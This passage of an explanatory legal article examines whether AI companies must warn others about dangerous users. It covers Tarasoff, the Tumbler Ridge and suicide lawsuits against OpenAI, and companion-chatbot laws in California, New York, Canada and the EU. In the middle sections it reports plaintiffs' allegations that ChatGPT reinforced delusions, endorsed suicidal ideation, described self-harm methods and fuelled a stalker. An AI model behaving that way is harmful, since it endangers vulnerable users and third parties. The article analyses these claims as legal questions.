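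In principle, an employer could search these records for early signs of bullying or fraud. But Illingworth knows of no case in which an employer disciplined someone for what they had typed into a company AI tool. Employees who knew about the searches might stop writing anything revealing. If the complaint is about a senior executive, that executive might be the person who orders the search.

A personal account keeps the conversation out of the employer's systems, although a court may still order someone to hand it over. Pasting in company documents creates a different risk. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, describes a 2026 case in which a British tribunal warned that uploading confidential material to an open tool such as ChatGPT effectively makes it public. An employer could use similar reasoning against someone who uploaded client records to ask whether they showed fraud, although the case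 wasn't about whistleblowing. Whistleblowing laws generally protect disclosures to particular recipients, such as a regulator, and a chatbot is unlikely to be one. In Australia, Clayton Utz warns that pasting in documents obtained under the Commission's orders could be a criminal offence.

The accused person can also attack the accuser's use of AI. Illingworth describes a woman without a lawyer who used ChatGPT to write her witness statement, and the man she had accused made her use of it part of his case against her.

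The clerk with the untraceable deliveries could avoid most of these problems by using her own account, leaving out names and documents, and asking only how to report a suspicion. ChatGPT could then tell her where to report it, but without the invoices it couldn't check whether they looked forged. She would still need to show them to someone with the authority to investigate.

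## Does the law require AI companies to warn anyone?

When someone tells ChatGPT about forged invoices, a suicide plan or a planned shooting, American law mostly lets OpenAI decide whether to tell anyone. The main exception is that it must report certain sexual crimes against children. Many of the people suing the company want courts to recognise a wider legal duty to warn a possible victim, or someone who can protect them, of a serious threat. Therapists in many states already have such a duty, and the two sides disagree about whether it should apply to a chatbot.

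### What therapists must do

Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff on 27 October 1969. Her parents alleged that two months earlier he had told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, that he intended to kill her. Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, then released him, and nobody warned Tatiana or her parents.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California let the parents of a woman killed by a patient pursue a claim against his therapists and the university. It held that if a therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect that person. Reasonable care could mean warning the intended victim, telling the police or taking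 some other step. One of the therapists had told the police, but the parents could still argue that this wasn't enough.

American law doesn't usually make people responsible for stopping someone else's violence. A passenger who overhears a threat on a bus, for example, can stay silent. The exception is a special relationship, such as the one between a therapist and a patient. According to Casebriefs' *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*, the police weren't liable because they had no such relationship with Tatiana Tarasoff.

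Two of the judges raised objections that apply equally to chatbots. Justice Mosk wanted to limit the duty to therapists who had actually predicted violence, because psychiatrists predict it so unreliably that a court can't say which of them should have foreseen it. Justice Clark opposed the duty altogether because he expected patients to stop confiding and therapists to protect themselves by sending too many harmless people to hospital.

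States have since adopted different rules. California narrowed its rule by statute, so a therapist is now liable only if the patient communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. The Texas Supreme Court refused in 1999 to recognise a duty to warn, although Texas law allows therapists to alert the police. Washington's supreme court went further than California in 2016 and extended the duty to foreseeable victims whom the patient had never named.

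### Does the rule fit a chatbot company?

Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, argued in an October court filing that OpenAI had a duty comparable to a therapist's duty to warn, because some people, including the shooter, used ChatGPT much as they would a therapist (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI answered that none of the company, its chief executive Sam Altman or ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law.

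OpenAI is right about the licence, but that may not settle the question, because California's courts have found special relationships outside therapy. In 2018 the state's supreme court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class.

A 1988 decision helps OpenAI more. The same court held that church pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a professional. The court was concerned in part that people might avoid seeking help if they feared that talking could put them in a psychiatric hospital. OpenAI can argue that if pastors who knew the man personally had no duty, there is even less reason to impose one on a software company. The plaintiffs can reply that the pastors did not run a commercial service that scanned conversations for danger.

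The standard of professional judgement is harder to apply to AI companies. A court can ask what a competent psychologist would have concluded after hearing a patient's threat, but it has no comparable standard for someone who reads a stranger's flagged messages. A classifier's score isn't a professional opinion either.

However, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs claim that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. If that is true, the case might satisfy even Mosk's narrower test, because people at the company had actually predicted violence. A court would then have to decide whether the reviewers' judgement counts when the company's leaders disagreed.

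The third element, an identifiable victim, is the weakest part of the Tumbler Ridge claims under California's rule. In 1980 the state's supreme court rejected a claim by parents whose son was killed by a young offender just released from custody. The offender had threatened to kill a child in the neighbourhood but had not said which one. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats in June 2025 reportedly concerned a shopping mall, but she later attacked her family and a school, so OpenAI could not have warned her victims individually.

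Requiring a named victim makes more sense when the main remedy is telephoning the victim than when it is calling the police, who can act on a threat without a name.

A stalking case in San Francisco fits the old rule better, because both the user and the target were known. A woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order did not require OpenAI to warn anyone, and the woman already knew she was in danger.

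### Why suicide raises different duties

Tarasoff concerned danger to another person. Two years later, a California appeals court refused to extend it to a psychiatrist whose patient had killed herself. Her parents argued that he should have told them about the risk, but the court thought confidentiality mattered more when the patient was a danger only to herself.

Therapists owe suicidal patients competent care, which in some cases could include calling a relative or arranging a hospital bed. But they owe this care to the patient, and the law often allows but does not require them to break confidentiality to save the patient's life. A therapist who tells no one about an adult's suicidal thoughts may therefore be acting lawfully, even where ignoring a threat to kill a named person could be unlawful.

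This helps to explain why the suicide lawsuits against OpenAI mostly rely on product liability instead. In the suits brought together in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the families say ChatGPT is a defective product. They allege that it reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal ideation and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

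In these cases, "failure to warn" is a term from product law that means failing to tell customers that a product is dangerous, as when a drug company leaves a side effect off the label. Adam Raine's parents made this claim in their original complaint, along with claims of defective design and negligence. They argued that OpenAI should have warned families about ChatGPT's risks, which is not the same as telling them that Adam was suicidal.

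In their complaint, Adam's parents address escalation mainly through the remedy they seek, a court order requiring OpenAI to notify parents when a child expresses suicidal ideation. If the case ends in a settlement or an award of money alone, the court may never rule on whether OpenAI should have contacted them.

### California and New York require referrals

California and New York have passed laws on companion chatbots. California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, a company must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm before it lets a companion chatbot talk to users. If a user expresses suicidal ideation, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The company doesn't have to tell a parent, a friend or the police.

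From 1 July 2027, the California Legislature's *CA SB243* also requires companies to report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports. According to an analysis for the Legislature, the reports must include the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year, but no information that identifies users.

An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal ideation, and independent auditors would have checked whether they complied, according to another analysis for the California Legislature. That would have revealed more than the number of referrals does. If a chatbot shows a helpline 10,000 times, the figure doesn't show whether it missed another 1,000 people in danger. Neither version requires companies to report what users did next.

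New York's law came into force on 5 November 2025. Section 1701, set out in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), requires an AI companion to have a protocol for "detecting and addressing" suicidal ideation or self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. The explicit duty to detect is useful because a company that never looks for signs of danger will have few people to refer. But Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* points out that the law doesn't define an "expression" of self-harm or explain what efforts are reasonable beyond the referral. A company could plausibly argue that an indirect hint doesn't count as an expression of self-harm.

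It is uncertain whether either law covers ChatGPT. California's definition depends on what a system can do, including whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT can arguably do both, especially for someone who uses it as a therapist with a name, as Sophie Rottenberg did. But the legislature's analysis contrasts general-use models such as ChatGPT and Gemini with products marketed as companions.

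New York's law covers systems that simulate a human relationship through sustained, personal conversations, according to Mitrani in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. It exempts systems that people use primarily for research, technical assistance or efficiency, as the business group EACCNY explains. OpenAI could argue that this exemption covers ChatGPT as a whole, even though some users treat it as a companion.

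The two laws also differ in who can enforce them. SB 243 lets people sue if a violation has injured them. In New York, the attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Neither law would have required anyone to tell Sophie's parents. ChatGPT gave her the 988 number, which is roughly the minimum both laws require. Varadarajan and colleagues found no clear link between this safeguard and people getting help.

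Neither law requires a referral or a call to the police when a user threatens someone else. A New York bill from March 2025 would have required companion chatbots to respond to possible physical or financial harm to others as well, according to BillTrack50 (2025), but section 1701 does not include that requirement.

The CHAT Act, a federal bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would go further for children by requiring companion chatbot companies to tell a parent immediately when a child's conversation involves suicidal ideation. That would leave little time for a human reviewer to rule out false alarms, or to notice that the parent is the person the child fears.

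### Canada's Bill C-34

On 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada's government introduced a broader bill, C-34. It would ban social media accounts for children under 16, regulate AI chatbots and create a Digital Safety Commission with powers to investigate and enforce the rules (DLA Piper, 2026).

Canada's Bill C-34 would place a "duty to act responsibly" on chatbot companies. According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, they would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and harmful behaviour by the chatbot, have emergency measures for crises, and publish a Digital Safety Plan describing how they had met their obligations. Global News reports that the crisis protocols would cover violence as well as suicide and self-harm, which makes the bill broader than the laws in California and New York. Two advocates told the outlet that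 the bill was a good start but that more would be needed.

Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots* describes a requirement to be transparent about reporting thresholds in a crisis. This suggests that a company would have to disclose its threshold for contacting the authorities, but could still choose that threshold. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have lawfully published its "credible and imminent" test in 2025, applied it to the Tumbler Ridge shooter and warned nobody. Publication could have helped, because the government, police and outside experts could have objected to the test before the shooting.

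The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement tabled on 19 October, lists protection against unreasonable search and seizure among the constitutional rights the bill may engage. A law that authorises a search must strike a reasonable balance between privacy and the state's aim, and intrude no more than reasonably necessary. A rule that forced companies to send private chats to the police would probably face closer scrutiny than one that made them publish a threshold. The statement is meant to inform debate and isn't a legal opinion on whether the bill is constitutional.

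The bill was at first reading, the earliest stage, when Parliament broke for the summer, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-34* (2026). It was still before Parliament when the government tabled the October statement.

### A European duty to tell the police

Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act may already require what the Tumbler Ridge families wanted. A hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information raising a suspicion that someone has committed, or is likely to commit, a crime that threatens a person's life or safety.

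Suspicion is a much lower threshold than credible and imminent planning. If the article covers ChatGPT, OpenAI's leaders would have found it harder to justify not reporting a similar user in France whose chats had divided the company's staff. But whether ChatGPT is a hosting service is debatable, because that category was written for companies, such as social networks, that store what users provide. The Act also doesn't impose a general duty to monitor users, and the article doesn't cover suicide unless a crime is involved.

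| Law | Suicide risk | Threats to others | Must the company alert someone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Refer the user to crisis services | Not covered | No |
| New York, section 1701 | Detect the risk and refer the user | Not covered | No |
| EU, Article 18 | Not covered unless a crime is involved | Report suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | Yes, the authorities, if the article covers chatbots |
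| Canada, Bill C-34 (proposed) | Emergency measures | Emergency measures | Apparently at the company's own threshold |

### What the courts have decided so far

No court seems to have ruled yet on whether an AI company has a duty to warn others about a dangerous user. The decisions up to early December 2026 mostly concern which courts should hear the cases and what the public may see.

The coordinated suicide and mental health cases against OpenAI are in a California state court. Judge Stephen Murphy brought the first 13 together at the end of January, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), and there are now 33. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* explains that one court can handle the pretrial work because the cases raise common questions of law and fact. Most concern what ChatGPT wrote. In a recent case described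 in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, a Lebanese father says ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib, to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer.

There are now 41 Tumbler Ridge cases in federal court in California, and they focus on OpenAI's failure to call the police. British Columbia's government joined in September. The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify law enforcement, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) adds that the province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Such an order could affect future users, which damages alone might not.

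OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company's argument that the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. These points are reasonable, because the police had visited the shooter's home and returned guns they had taken. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing her account was in California, and that some families could recover very little under the province's wrongful death rules. The location could also affect whether OpenAI had a duty to warn, since a court in British Columbia wouldn't have to follow Tarasoff.

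In November, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 cases. It denied any duty to warn and argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots in the same way as books and video games. In a 2025 case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to accept that a chatbot's output was speech. Even if the California judge accepts OpenAI's argument, it seems a poor answer to the claim about the police, because that claim concerns what OpenAI's staff did after reading the chats.

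OpenAI has used a stronger defence in the case over the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. OpenAI also says it found the suspect's account only after the attack, so there was no internal debate like the one in June 2025.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs to be released on 8 December, except for material about weapons and explosives, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs should let outsiders judge how credible the threat looked in June 2025. In the ruling, Corley also describes the user as someone who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues, which may make it harder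 for OpenAI to argue that it had no special reason for concern.

Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. The Act, a federal law, restricts when companies can disclose users' messages, but it lets them give messages to the authorities in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. That exception would cover an attack planned for tomorrow much more clearly than violent talk with no date, so companies would have a legal reason to wait for signs that a threat is imminent, but only if the Act applies. Corley was deciding only whether to keep the logs sealed, so it remains unsettled whether the Act covers ChatGPT.

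### The case for a duty

The plaintiffs' best argument is that OpenAI knew about the danger. Software flagged the account and employees allegedly asked to call the police, so a duty to warn looks less unfair here than it would if the company couldn't have noticed. OpenAI replies that the chats did not meet its threshold. The company chose that threshold itself, and Giansante, writing for the Canadian legal clinic, objects to letting a company make that choice.

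Laura Reiley has compared her daughter Sophie's chatbot with a human therapist, who works under rules that limit confidentiality. This is a fair criticism of ChatGPT, but those rules might not have helped Sophie. She was an adult who threatened nobody else, so in California, at least, a therapist would probably have had no Tarasoff duty to tell her parents. A legal duty modelled on that of therapists would do more for victims of violence than for most of the suicidal users described in the lawsuits.

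In demanding a court order, British Columbia assumes that OpenAI can do better, and the company's size supports this. A therapist might face a serious threat to a third person only a few times in a career. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in one quarter, so it could use the results to train its reviewers. But its size also leads to more mistakes, and a reviewer who sees only a chat knows less about a user than a therapist knows about a patient.

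### The case against it

OpenAI has said that unnecessary police involvement can distress users, and a badly designed duty would make it more common. Suppose a company must pay damages *L* if it fails to report someone who goes on to attack, while each report costs it *c* in staff time. If *p* is the chance that a user will attack, reporting is cheaper than silence whenever

*p* × *L* > *c*

If *L* were $10 million and *c* were $200 (both figures are invented), the company would save money by reporting anyone with more than a one in 50,000 chance of attacking. Police could visit tens of thousands of harmless people for each attacker, and the company would pay nothing for those visits. If it also had to pay $10,000 for each unfounded report, the threshold would rise to about one in 1,000. Few legislators would want to fine a company for an honest warning, so it would be simpler to limit the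 duty to serious threats and protect companies that make a reasonable judgement in good faith.

Justice Clark's other fear, that people would stop confiding, has since become the main objection to alerts about suicide. Stacey Freedenthal makes the same prediction about chatbots. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared American states over time and found that requiring therapists to warn third parties increased homicides by about 5%. If so, nearly one in 20 homicides in those states would not have happened without the duty. That seems too high, since presumably few killers would otherwise have confided in a therapist who could stop them, and states that adopted a duty may have differed in other ways. The study is still a good reason not to assume that more warnings mean less violence.

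Civil liberties groups such as EFF object to the monitoring needed to produce warnings. One reply is that OpenAI already scans conversations, so a duty to act on what its staff have read needn't increase surveillance. A duty to scan conversations would be a bigger step. American courts generally treat a company's voluntary scanning as private conduct, but if the law required it, they might treat the company as an agent of the state and apply constitutional limits on searches.

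However, if the duty covers only what a company knows, the company can avoid it by not looking. OpenAI's defence in the Florida case shows why a company might prefer not to know, since it can't easily be blamed for a plan it never saw. New York partly addresses this by requiring reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation, but the requirement doesn't cover violence. Regulators could also require companies to test their detection software on staged conversations and publish the error rates, which would expose deliberate ignorance without giving the state anyone's messages.

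Offering alerts can also create legal risk. In American law, someone who volunteers to protect another person can be liable for doing it carelessly, particularly if others relied on them. A mother who linked her account to her son's and then received no alert might have a stronger claim against OpenAI than a mother it had promised nothing. Companies might respond by promising less, so a law that encourages alerts should probably protect companies that run them with reasonable care.

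A narrow duty to report threats against other people seems justified despite these objections. It could apply when trained reviewers have read the messages and believe a user poses a serious threat to someone else's life, whether or not the user has named a victim or a date. If the plaintiffs are right about the two employees, this duty would probably have required OpenAI to call the Canadian police in June 2025. It would not have applied to the shooter's second account, which OpenAI found only after the attack.
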